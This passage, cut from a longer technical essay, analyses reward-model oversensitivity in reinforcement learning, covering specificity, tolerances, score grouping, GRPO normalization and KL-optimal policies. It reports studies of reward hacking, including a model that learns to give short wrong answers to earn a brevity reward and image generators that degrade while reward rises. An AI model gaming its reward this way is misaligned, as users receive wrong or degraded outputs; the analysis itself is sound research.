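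$$S(\varepsilon) = P\big[\,|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) = u(b)\,\big]$$

Oversensitivity is 1 − S(ε). The word "specificity" comes from medical testing, where it means the share of healthy people who test negative.

Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of pairs in which the score gap has the same sign as the gap in true utility, where the sign can be positive, negative or zero. Under this definition, a tied pair counts as correct only if the two scores are exactly equal. So if a share *q* of the pairs are tied, accuracy is a weighted average of the two measures at zero tolerance:

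$$\text{accuracy} = (1-q)\,D(0) + q\,S(0)$$

Suppose 30% of pairs are tied, and a reward model has a discriminative ability of 0.98 and a specificity of 0. Its accuracy over all pairs is 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.69. If a benchmark leaves out the tied pairs, its accuracy is 0.98.

Neither number is much use for finding oversensitivity. The 0.98 contains no information about ties, and although the 0.69 does, almost any continuous reward model has a specificity near zero when ε is zero. The formula still holds when ε is positive if accuracy also counts scores within ε as equal.

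*Ties Matter* (2023) makes a similar separation for automatic metrics, which are programs that score the quality of generated text. Each pair of responses has three possible outcomes (a tie, or either response winning), and the paper scores ties and rankings separately because overall accuracy can hide an imbalance between them. One of its statistics, the share of human ties that the metric also scores as ties, corresponds to specificity. Another, the share of untied pairs that the metric ranks correctly, corresponds to discriminative ability.

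### Ties as a defect

Other researchers treat tied scores as a flaw. *IRPM* (2026) reports that a language model grading one response at a time gave both responses in a pair the same score 8.2% of the time on average, and takes this as a sign that discrimination could improve. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared language models' ratings with GPT-4's preferences and found that agreement rose sharply, to 92.6% in one case, when ties counted as correct. It concludes that ratings of single responses lack discriminative power.

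That conclusion follows if one response in each pair really is better. But when every pair is labeled with a winner, a tie never counts as correct, so these results can't distinguish missed differences from real ties. *IRPM* reduced ties by averaging eight grades for each response, and suggests that the few remaining ties are probably ambiguous cases. Averaging would also break many ties between equally good responses, because two averages of eight grades seldom match exactly. *IRPM* gives a tie half credit, so breaking ties at random doesn't lower the expected score.

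### A worked example

The paper that introduced the term "oversensitivity" includes an example small enough to check by hand. The prompt is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019." The tournament has several events, so it has several winners, and the example scores six right names and two wrong ones. ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, gave these scores:

- Right names: 0.074, 0.084, 0.042, 0.048, 0.031 and 0.032
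- Wrong names: 0.035 and 0.031

There are 12 ways to pair a right name with a wrong one. With ε at 0.008, a right name has to score above 0.043 to be ranked clearly above the wrong name at 0.035, and three do. Four right names score more than ε above the wrong name at 0.031. ArmoRM therefore ranks the right name clearly higher in 7 of 12 pairs, a discriminative ability of 58%. In the other five pairs, the scores are within 0.007 of each other, so ArmoRM failed to separate the names but didn't rank a wrong name clearly above a right one.

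Of the 16 equal pairs, 15 are between right names and one is between the two wrong names. Only three pairs have scores within 0.008 of each other: the right names scoring 0.031 and 0.032, the right names scoring 0.042 and 0.048, and the two wrong names. Specificity is therefore 3 of 16, or 19%.

*Ties Matter* also considers the reverse question of how often a metric is right when it separates two responses. Here, 20 of the 28 pairs have a score gap above 0.008, and only 7 of those 20 contain a right name and a wrong one. The names in the other 13 are equally correct or equally incorrect. Unlike specificity, this figure depends on how common ties are, but it is closer to what a policy would encounter if it sampled these eight answers.

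The paper also gives scores from Skywork V1, another public reward model, with ε at 3. These scores separate 10 of the 12 unequal pairs, as the paper reports. The reported specificity of 25%, or 4 of 16, seems to be an error, because the printed scores allow at most 3 of 16. Either figure means that most equal pairs got clearly different scores, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the point of the example.

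### Choosing the tolerance

As ε increases, discriminative ability falls or stays the same, while specificity rises or stays the same. Counting the ArmoRM pairs again at several values of ε shows how steep the tradeoff is.

| Tolerance ε | Unequal pairs separated correctly | Equal pairs counted as tied | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 0 of 16 (0%) | 38% |
| 0.008 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 of 16 (19%) | 39% |
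| 0.02 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 42% |
| 0.042 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 13 of 16 (81%) | 53% |
| 0.06 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 50% |

No tolerance works well here because the gaps among right names are as large as the gaps between right and wrong names. If a reward model scored every right name between 0.07 and 0.08 and every wrong name between 0.03 and 0.04, a tolerance of 0.02 would give 100% on both measures. So low specificity at one tolerance could mean the tolerance is too small. It's stronger evidence of a problem if, as the tolerance increases, specificity stays low until most of the discriminative ability is lost.

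A specificity figure means little without its tolerance ε and the discriminative ability at that ε, because a large enough ε will bring specificity to 100%.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Raw tolerances can't be compared between reward models. The Wimbledon example uses a tolerance of 0.008 for ArmoRM and 3 for Skywork V1. With a tolerance of 3, all eight ArmoRM scores would tie.

Scores for different prompts may not be comparable. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. *RLBFF* (2025) gives the example of a score of −14.5, which can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores of conventional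 reward models as relative, uncalibrated and lacking a probabilistic interpretation.

In theory, a Bradley-Terry gap corresponds to a predicted win rate. Skywork V1's developers trained it with this loss, so under that interpretation, a tolerance of 3 counts two responses as tied even if 95% of people would prefer one of them. Even with such a generous tolerance, at most 3 of the 16 equal pairs count as tied. People seem unlikely to have such lopsided preferences between correct names, so the gaps are probably much too large to take literally as predictions.

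A common solution is to rescale the scores before comparing models. Razin and colleagues do this when they compare reward variance, because multiplying every score by *c* multiplies the variance by *c*² without making the reward model any better at telling responses apart. In its benchmark tests, the paper that introduced oversensitivity rescales the scores separately for each prompt and sets the tolerance at 10% of their spread. If spread means the highest score minus the lowest, ArmoRM's tolerance on the Wimbledon prompt would be 0.0053, giving a discriminative ability of 8 of 12 and a specificity of 2 of 16.

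Rescaling by prompt makes the result depend on which responses are in the set. In the rainbow example, with "red" at 5, "green" at 3 and "brown" at 1, the spread is 4, so the tolerance is 0.4 and "red" and "green" don't tie. Adding a line of gibberish that scores −45 raises the spread to 50 and the tolerance to 5. "Red" and "green" then tie, but "brown" also ties with both of them, even though the three original scores haven't changed.

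Nearly identical scores cause the opposite problem. If the scores for seven correct colors all lie between 3.001 and 3.007, rescaling stretches these tiny gaps until the lowest and highest scores are far apart. GRPO also stretches small gaps when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so whether a gap is negligible depends partly on how the training algorithm will use it.

### Averaging the two measures

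An unweighted average of discriminative ability and specificity is convenient for ranking reward models. By the accuracy formula, it equals accuracy on a dataset in which half the pairs are tied. Using it means either assuming that half of all pairs are tied or deciding for some other reason that the two error rates matter equally.

Averaging discriminative ability and specificity can produce odd rankings. The reward model with a discriminative ability of 0.98 and a specificity of 0 averages 0.49, while a useless reward model that gives every response the same score averages 0.50. With 30% ties, their accuracies would be 0.69 and 0.30, which reverses the order.

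How common ties are during training depends on the task and the policy. If responses are simply right or wrong and the policy is right with probability *p*, two independent responses tie with probability

$$q = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

On right-or-wrong tasks, the share of pairs that tie is never below 50%, and it reaches 82% when the policy is right 90% or 10% of the time. Equal weighting therefore gives specificity too little weight, if anything. But if there are five levels of quality and the policy is equally likely to produce each, only 20% of pairs tie, and discriminative ability should get four times the weight of specificity.

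Even with the right weights, the average counts every error equally, regardless of size. Scoring a better response slightly too close to a worse one counts as much as scoring it far below. When two responses are equally good, a gap just over the tolerance counts as much as one ten times larger, although the larger gap would usually move the policy more.

### Whether responses can be equally good

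Measuring specificity requires pairs of responses with equal true utility. If true utility were as fine-grained as the reward model's scores, such pairs would almost never occur. The theory of oversensitivity therefore assumes that quality comes in a few levels. This assumption is reasonable when the task is to name a Wimbledon winner, but harder to defend when the task is to write an essay.

One argument for measuring specificity separately is that people can't perceive very small differences in quality. If no reader can tell which of two paragraphs is better, even after reading both carefully, it's hard to see what a higher score for one would represent. A reward model that learns from human judgments also has no obvious source of information about differences that no human can detect.

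This argument supports a tolerance more than it supports levels. If fifty drafts of a letter each have one more slightly clumsy phrase than the last, readers can't tell any draft from the next, but they can easily tell the first from the fiftieth. If each draft were as good as its neighbor, all fifty would be equally good, which is false. A system with a few levels has to put two indistinguishable neighbors on different levels somewhere. A continuous score with tiny gaps between neighbors would describe the drafts better.

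Another argument comes from research on human ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how to check a language-model judge against human raters when more than one rating of an item could be correct. For example, two people might reasonably disagree about how helpful a long answer is, or whether a remark is toxic in a given culture. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls this condition rating indeterminacy.

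Guerdan and colleagues compare forced-choice ratings, where a rater has to pick one option even if several seem reasonable, with response sets, where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. The researchers then model a forced-choice result as the product of how raters interpret the item, the mistakes they make when their attention lapses, and how they pick one option when they would accept more than one.

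Forced choice can hide the difference between a tie and a preference. Suppose 20% of raters think only response *a* could reasonably win, 20% think only *b* could, and 60% would accept either verdict. If the 60% pick *a* three times out of four, perhaps because it appears first, then *a* wins 65% of the votes. The votes would be the same if 65% of raters firmly preferred *a* and the rest firmly preferred *b*. A reward model trained on either set of votes would learn the same reward gap.

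Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial language models to judge the toxicity of online comments. The usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected when the researchers accounted for indeterminacy. This is decent evidence that forced-choice labels can mislead people who evaluate judges, though toxicity ratings aren't comparisons of response quality.

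Indeterminacy also doesn't show that two responses are equally good. Raters who don't know whether a question about a sprained ankle comes from a patient or a nursing student could reasonably judge either response better, but no rater who knows who is asking would judge them equally good.

The most serious objection is that two correct responses may still differ slightly in quality. Even on the Wimbledon prompt, someone who asks for "a winner" may expect a singles champion and be slightly less satisfied with a doubles champion. If so, a score gap between the two names could be right, and a measure that counts it as oversensitivity would wrongly penalize the reward model.

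Bad responses also differ in quality. Roger Federer lost the 2019 Wimbledon men's singles final, so naming him as the winner is closer to correct than naming a footballer. A benchmark that treats all wrong answers as equally bad would count any difference between the rewards for these two answers as an error. Coarser quality levels therefore make reward models look more oversensitive than they are.

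But a real difference between two responses doesn't justify an arbitrarily large reward gap. If 52% of users prefer "red" to "green", the best Bradley-Terry gap is 0.08. A gap of 2 would predict that 88% prefer "red", and even someone who thinks no two responses are exactly equal could object to that prediction. To accommodate this view, the definition of specificity could replace "equal true utility" with "true utility that differs by less than δ", where δ is the smallest difference worth training on. The measure would no longer need levels, but it would require choosing δ as well as ε.

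### Labels that would settle a case

For factual questions, an answer key is usually enough if the prompt makes clear what counts as a complete answer. For example, the prompt "Name any champion from any event at Wimbledon 2019" would remove most of the doubt about doubles players.

Judging open-ended responses requires more information than a single vote provides. Raters should know who is asking and why, and should be able to mark a tie or mark more than one verdict as reasonable. Offering both options separates "these are equally good" from "I could defend either choice". Asking the same raters again later would help separate careless answers from stable opinions.

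An even split among raters isn't enough to establish a tie, because two groups may have strong and opposite preferences. A further test is to improve one response slightly, for instance by correcting a small error. If the two were equally good before, raders should now prefer the improved one. If raters are as divided as before, the responses probably have different merits that raters weigh differently, so they shouldn't be counted as a tie. The improvement has to be noticeable for the test to be informative.

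Estimating a win rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 independent judgments. Few developers could collect that many for every pair, but they could more easily test one feature at a time. To test spacing, for example, they could take a few hundred responses, add redundant spacing to a copy of each, and ask raters to compare the two versions. If nearly all raters call the versions tied, then a reward model that consistently scores one version higher by more than ε is oversensitive to spacing. If raters consistently prefer the original, the reward model should score it higher, but developers would still need to determine by how much.

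## What the mathematical results establish

The paper that introduced the term "oversensitivity" also proves two results about a simplified reward model. The first is that continuous scores can rank every unequal pair of responses correctly and still give different scores to the responses in most equally good pairs. The second is that merging scores at well-placed thresholds fixes much of this problem. The proofs are sound for tasks with two quality levels. They don't fully extend to three, and they don't imply that merged scores train a better policy.

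### Scores as utility plus bias

For a given prompt, the model writes the score of response *a* as

$$r(a) = s\,u(a) + d + \eta(a)$$

Here u(a) is the true utility of response a, a whole number, and s is the score gap between neighboring utility levels. The offset d is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison. The bias η(a) depends on the response. A given response always has the same bias, so the probabilities below come from picking responses at random. The paper treats the biases of different responses as independent draws from one distribution, regardless of the responses' utility.

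In the simplest version, the bias is uniform between −s/2 and s/2. Responses at level 1 always score above d + s/2 and responses at level 0 always score below it, so the scores rank every unequal pair correctly.

To find the specificity, measure scores in units of s, so that a tolerance of 0.1 means a tenth of a level. The difference T between two biases lies between −1 and 1 and has density 1 − |t|, a triangle with its peak at zero. For two equally good responses, the score gap is just T. The probability that it exceeds ε in one direction or the other is the area of two small triangles with sides 1 − ε, which is (1 − ε)². So

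$$S(\varepsilon) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$$

If one response is a level better than the other, the gap is 1 + T. It fails to exceed ε only when T is at or below −(1 − ε), a single triangle with sides ε and area ε²/2. So

$$D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

Responses two or more levels apart always differ by more than one level in score, so including them only raises discriminative ability.

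With the tolerance ε at 0.1, discriminative ability is 0.995 and specificity is 0.19, so the reward model separates nearly all the unequal pairs but also 81% of the equal ones. The average of the two measures is highest at ε = 2/3, where it is 5/6, with discriminative ability at 7/9 and specificity at 8/9.

These numbers depend on the bias being as large as it can be without reversing any pair. If the bias spanned only a fifth of a level, a tolerance of 0.1 would give a specificity of 0.75 and a discriminative ability of 1. So a reward model that orders every pair correctly can still be severely oversensitive, but it doesn't have to be at tolerances above zero.

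### Where the threshold goes

Replacing each score with 1 if it is above d + s/2, and with 0 otherwise, makes discriminative ability and specificity both equal to 1 at any tolerance below a full level. With more levels, using one threshold between each neighboring pair gives the same result.

A threshold can do this because it depends on where the scores lie, while a tolerance depends only on the distance between them. With the offset at zero, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 belong to different levels although they differ by only 0.2, while scores of −0.4 and 0.4 belong to the same level although they differ by 0.8.

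The developer has to know where the levels are, though. Suppose the threshold cuts through a level at a distance δ from its center, again in units of s. Two responses from that level land on opposite sides with probability 2(½ − δ)(½ + δ), so specificity within the level is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\delta^2$$

The paper's appendix prints this with −½, apparently by mistake, since specificity would then be negative at δ = 0. A threshold through the middle of a level gives a specificity of ½ there. Raw scores have higher specificity once ε exceeds 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. The mid-level threshold puts half of the better responses in the same group as the worse ones, so discriminative ability also falls to ½.

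Smaller errors in the threshold are tolerable. If two levels are equally common and the threshold is a tenth of a level too high, discriminative ability is 0.90 and specificity is 0.91. Their average stays above 5/6, the maximum for raw scores, until the error reaches about 0.18 of a level. But any threshold inside a level separates some nearly identical raw scores by a full level, which never happens when the raw scores are used directly.

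In practice, the developer doesn't know s or d, and both can change from prompt to prompt. Reward clustering, the paper's practical method, has to estimate the groups from the scores, and the theorems don't cover errors in that estimate.

### Gaussian bias

Uniform bias has hard limits, so the reward model never ranks a worse response above a better one. Real reward models do. The paper therefore repeats the analysis with normally distributed bias of standard deviation σ. The signal-to-noise ratio ρ = s/σ measures how large one level of quality is compared with the bias. With two levels and ε in units of s, the raw scores have

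$$D = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho(1-\varepsilon)}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad S = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt 2}\right) - 1$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent biases has a standard deviation of √2 σ. With a threshold midway between the levels, the two-group scores have

$$D = \Phi(\rho/2)^2, \qquad S = 1 - 2\,\Phi(\rho/2)\,\Phi(-\rho/2)$$

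The square appears because both responses must be on the correct side. Neither formula contains ε, since grouped scores are either equal or a full level apart.

For ρ = 2 and a tolerance of zero, the formulas give these results:

| | Raw scores | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal pairs in the right order | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Unequal pairs tied | 0% | 26.7% |
| Unequal pairs reversed | 7.9% | 2.5% |
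| Equal pairs tied | 0% | 73.3% |

Grouping the scores lowers discriminative ability from 0.92 to 0.71, but the lost pairs become ties, and reversals become much rarer. When the grouped scores rank one response of an unequal pair higher, they are right 97% of the time, compared with 92% for raw scores. A tie gives the policy no information about which response is better, while a reversal pushes it toward the worse one. Discriminative ability counts ties and reversals as equal failures, so it makes grouping look more harmful than it probably is.

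A tolerance of zero is unfair to raw scores because their specificity is then always zero. At ρ = 2, the best tolerance for raw scores is about 0.85, where their discriminative ability is 0.59 and their specificity is 0.77, for an average of 0.68. The grouped scores average 0.72, which is still slightly better.

The paper proves that, in the Gaussian model, grouping raises specificity at every ρ for tolerances up to 1/√2, about 0.71. It also proves that grouping raises the average of the two measures at every ρ for all tolerances below a full level. To prove the second result, the researchers find the tolerance at which grouping raises the average least, which is the smaller of ½ + 2 ln 2/ρ² and 1, and show that the gain is still positive there. For ρ between about 1.67 and 4.2, their algebraic bound is too loose, so they split the range into seven intervals and compute a positive lower bound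 for each.

The gain is only about 0.012 (0.564 against 0.552) when ρ is near 1.2 and the tolerance is near 1. It also shrinks toward zero as ρ becomes very large, because raw scores then have little bias to remove.

At ρ = 1.2, the result depends on excluding tolerances above one level, because raw scores with a tolerance of 1.46 would average 0.566, slightly more than the grouped scores. I wouldn't read much into differences this small.

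### More than two levels

The researchers acknowledge that their theory assumes two levels of utility, and say that it should generalize cleanly to more levels. It does with uniform bias, but with Gaussian bias the two general results do not hold at some tolerances.

With ρ = 2, three equally common levels, and a threshold midway between each neighboring pair, a response at the middle level can cross a threshold in either direction. Grouping therefore has a specificity of 0.52 at that level instead of 0.73, and 0.66 across all three levels. Raw scores have a specificity of 0.68 at a tolerance of 0.7, which is inside the range where grouping is supposed to have higher specificity. The result about the average also fails, because the average is 0.741 for raw scores at a tolerance of 0.9 and 0.737 for grouped scores.

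These failures are narrow and occur at tolerances that few developers would choose. At a tolerance of 0.1, grouping does much better, with an average of 0.74 against 0.52. The practical advice therefore still holds for small tolerances, although the guarantee does not hold for every tolerance.

Using too few levels is a bigger risk. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model draws a box around an object in a photo and is rewarded for the box's overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared training on the exact overlap with training on a pass-or-fail reward, with a pass mark of 0.5 or 0.75. With every method, about 78% of boxes had an overlap of at least 0.5. On tests stricter than their own pass mark, the pass-or-fail versions did worse than the version trained on exact overlap, and sampling more boxes during training didn't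 close the gap.

The pass-or-fail runs also used a different training algorithm, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Overlap is an exact measurement, so merging its values removes useful information without removing any bias. Merging the scores of a learned reward model would remove some bias too.

The result doesn't depend heavily on giving both measures equal weight. At ρ = 2 and a tolerance of zero, raw scores come out ahead only if discriminative ability gets more than 77% of the weight. That much weight would be hard to justify on right-or-wrong tasks, where ties are common. It could be reasonable on tasks with many levels, but the two-level formulas don't apply to those tasks.

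### From pairs of responses to policies

All of these results are about pairs. Other theorems bear on the separate question of whether grouping leads to a better policy.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a reassuring result about raw scores in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They consider any reward that scores the better response higher in every unequal pair, even if it gives equally good responses different scores. The policy that maximizes this reward minus a KL penalty has higher expected true utility than the starting policy, as long as the starting policy can produce every response and some responses are better than others.

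The proof uses the known form of the optimal policy, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Every response at a higher level gets a larger multiplier than every response at a lower level. Probability therefore moves from worse levels to better ones, even if it is spread unevenly within a level.

Raw scores with uniform bias meet this condition, even at a specificity of 0.19, so oversensitivity alone can't make the optimal policy worse than the starting model. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or guarantee that training reaches the optimum. It also doesn't apply to Gaussian bias, which reverses the order of some pairs.

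For Gaussian bias, one can work out the optimal policy directly. The multiplier exp(r/β) contains a factor exp(η/β) from the bias. If the bias has the same distribution for good and bad responses and the policy can choose among a great many responses, this factor has the same average in both groups, so it cancels. The share of good responses is then exactly what training on true utility would produce. For example, if half of the starting responses are good and β = s/2, the optimal policy gives a good response 88% of the time, with or without the bias.

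The bias still moves the policy further from the starting model than necessary. At ρ = 2, the KL divergence in this example is 0.83, and 0.50 of that comes from favoring responses with high bias. A user might notice that the answers all have the same style.

In the Gaussian model, grouping provably improves the average of the pairwise measures but doesn't produce a better optimal policy. At the same β, the policy trained on two groups gives a good response 76% of the time. That share can't exceed 84%, however small β is, because 16% of the responses in the upper group are bad and the grouped scores don't distinguish them from the good ones. With raw scores, the share approaches 100% as β shrinks. Part of the difference arises because the raw-score policy moves further from the starting model. When both policies move equally far, they produce about the same share of good responses (77% for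 raw scores and 76% for grouped ones).

That conclusion depends heavily on the bias having the same spread at both levels. Suppose the standard deviation is half a level for good responses and a full level for bad ones. The highest scores then belong mostly to bad responses. As β falls, the share of good responses from the raw-score policy rises to 66% at β = 0.75s, then drops to 50% at β = 0.375s and only 12% at β = 0.25s. This decline looks like reward hacking. With two groups and the same midway threshold, the share of good responses keeps rising as β falls, up to a limit of 73%.

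I think this is the best theoretical argument for grouping, but it depends on unequal spread, and the paper's proofs assume equal spread. The researchers say equal spread probably wouldn't hold in practice.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a similar model, in which the score is true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not vanishingly rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores while staying very close to the starting model and having no more true utility than it does. If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, the true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

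A normal distribution is light-tailed, so the Gaussian model is one of the safe cases. There is some evidence that real scores are also light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. This is only suggestive, because they measured the whole score and not the error in it. They also think error and utility are probably not independent in practice.

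A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. A reward with a few fixed levels is bounded, which is a reason to group scores even if specificity doesn't matter. Clipping extreme scores would also bound the reward, without merging scores in the middle of the range.

Grouping could also slow training, because it reduces the variance of the scores. In the Gaussian model with ρ = 2 and equally common levels, it halves that variance, though GRPO's rescaling would offset some of the reduction. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee faster training. Razin and colleagues prove that for almost any two accuracy levels, there are reward models with those accuracies where the more accurate one raises true utility much more slowly.

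## How reinforcement learning acts on score differences between equals

How much a score difference between two equally good responses affects training depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides score differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a small difference has little effect when the group also contains much worse responses, and a large effect when it doesn't.

### One update on two groups

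Suppose a reward model scores bad responses near 0 and good responses near 1, and the policy writes four responses to each prompt. On one prompt, two responses are bad and two are good. On another, all four are good.

| Group | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad, two good | 0.00, 0.01, 1.00, 1.03 | 0.505 | −1.01, −0.99, 0.97, 1.03 |
| All good | 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

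Both groups contain good responses that score 1.00 and 1.03. In the mixed group, their advantages differ by 0.06 and are both positive, so the update makes both responses more likely. In the all-good group, with the same 0.03 score gap, their advantages differ by 2.68, 45 times as much, and have opposite signs. The update therefore makes the response that scored 1.00 less likely, even though it is a good response.

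Dividing by the standard deviation also gives every group the same total weight, because the squared advantages add up to the number of responses. Score differences between responses of equal quality account for 0.05% of that total in the mixed group and 100% in the all-good group.

All-good groups become more common as the policy improves. If the policy is right with probability *p*, eight independent responses are all right or all wrong with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is under 1% when *p* is 0.5, 43% when it is 0.9 and 92% when it is 0.99. Irrelevant score differences should therefore affect training more as the policy gets better at a task. This is an inference from the formula, and it assumes that the scores of good responses don't move closer to exact ties during training. The experiments described below mostly concern groups of failures, so they don't test it directly. On very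 hard prompts, a policy that is right 10% of the time also produces uniform groups 43% of the time.

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The two good responses' advantages then differ by 0.03 in both groups. The all-good group still pushes the policy toward the response that scored 1.03, but its largest advantage is 0.015, compared with 0.52 in the mixed group.

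### The optimum under a KL penalty

One update changes the policy only slightly, so the damage depends on where repeated updates lead. With a KL penalty, the destination is the optimal policy that Nishimori and colleagues used in their proof:

$$p^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. For any policy π, writing out the KL divergence from π to this distribution gives

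$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{start}}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \log Z$$

Multiplying by −β and rearranging turns this into a statement about the training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{start}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is p*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this standard proof.

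Dividing the optimal probabilities of two responses *a* and *b* cancels Z and leaves their odds:

$$\frac{p^*(a|x)}{p^*(b|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(b|x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

With β at 0.05, a score gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The formula doesn't include true utility, so the factor is the same whether *a* is better than *b* or equally good.

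Raising β weakens the effect, but it also weakens the push toward right answers. At β = 0.5, a score gap of 0.1 between equally good answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by only 1.2. A gap of 1 between a right and a wrong answer multiplies the odds of the right one by 7.4, compared with almost 500 million at β = 0.05.

GRPO departs from this formula because it divides rewards by their standard deviation but does not rescale the KL penalty. For a given prompt, this is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation. In the all-good group above, a β of 0.05 acts like a β of about 0.0006. That number is not a forecast, because the standard deviation changes as the policy changes and most training runs stop well short of the optimum. Still, the penalty restrains the policy least on prompts where the scores are nearly tied.

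### Lost variety and displaced quality

The most direct harm is a loss of variety. Suppose the starting model names each of the seven colors of the rainbow equally often, and the reward model's scores for them are spaced 0.1 apart. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy names the top-scoring color 86% of the time, up from 14%, and the five lowest-scoring colors less than 2% of the time combined. This doesn't hurt a user who wants just one color, but someone who asks for story ideas and then asks for different ones would notice the lack of variety.

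Reinforcement learning can also favor a feature that many responses share. If 10% of the starting model's responses open with a compliment and the reward model gives those responses an extra 0.1, the share rises to 45% at β = 0.05 and 94% at β = 0.02. As long as the responses are equally good, only the style changes. Quality falls if the policy can gain more reward by adding the feature than by improving the answer.

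*Discretizing Reward Models* treats this as the normal case, assuming that a policy learns the reward model's bias more easily than it learns true utility. A proof in Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, shows what can follow when one part of a reward is easier to earn than another. Their model adds a reward for correctness to an equal reward for something easier, such as brevity. The policy chooses between going for brevity, which always earns its reward, and going for correctness, which sometimes fails. If *η* is the chance that one response earns both rewards and *ρ* is the chance that an attempt at correctness otherwise succeeds, going for brevity earns more on average by

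$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

times the value of one reward. That is positive unless one of the two chances is 100%.

In one calculation, *ρ* is 0.9 and *η* is 0.1, so the difference is only 0.09. The policy initially puts 45% probability on correctness and 5% on brevity. Training first raises the probability of correctness, then reverses and moves almost all the probability to brevity. The same happens with Dr. GRPO, so dropping the standard deviation doesn't always prevent this.

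The same thing happened in real training. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on the sum of the two rewards, it solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 58% when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers. In one of their examples, a smaller model had to find the remainder when a huge power is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it gave a correct solution of 205 tokens (words or pieces of words), but after training on the sum, it gave a wrong answer of 8 tokens with no working. A brevity reward as large as the correctness reward is a much stronger incentive than most score gaps between equals, so these results are closer to a worst case than a typical one.

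### Near-ties in image generation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, link reward hacking in text-to-image generation to near-ties in reward scores. They trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with a version of GRPO, using eight images per prompt. Images from the same prompt often look alike, and the reward models gave them almost the same score. Dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation turned negligible gaps into full-size advantages, an effect the researchers call "illusory advantage".

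They describe the update size as proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. That is right for a fixed score gap, but if all the gaps in a group shrink together, σ shrinks with them and the advantages stay the same size. A group of near-identical images therefore gets an update of the same size as other groups, even though the score differences behind it may be meaningless.

Training went wrong with both reward models examined closely. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were closer together within each group, and its images deteriorated sooner. This fits the explanation, but two reward models can differ in many other ways.

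The benchmark scores show less damage than the example images do. On a test of whether images match their prompts, the generator trained on HPSv2 fell from 61.3 to 58.8, while the one trained on UnifiedReward rose to 63.6. Three automatic measures of image quality not used in training rose slightly for both. The evidence of visual damage is therefore mostly the example images, and standard metrics could easily have missed the damage.

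Their remedy replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other seven images that it beats. The best version, which uses a separate reward model to compare images in pairs, scored 69.5 on the same test. In a more controlled experiment, they kept UnifiedReward and only converted its scores into win rates. The dark drift became much weaker, and the test score rose slightly, from 63.6 to 64.3.

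Wang and colleagues take this as support for their account of near-ties, but in the worked example, win rates amplify differences between equally good responses at least as much as raw scores do. The win rates in both groups are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the all-good group, GRPO normalizes them to the same advantages as the raw scores. In the mixed group, the advantage gap between the two good responses grows from 0.06 with raw scores to 0.89 with win rates.

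Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. With win rates, the best of eight untied images always gets an advantage of 1.53. With raw scores, an image that scores far above seven others with similar scores gets 2.65. This may be why training was more stable, and it matches Lian and colleagues' explanation of their video results. The *Pref-GRPO* comparisons don't include a run that uses the same scores without dividing by the standard deviation, which would test the effect of that division directly.

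### Tiny rewards and the dark room

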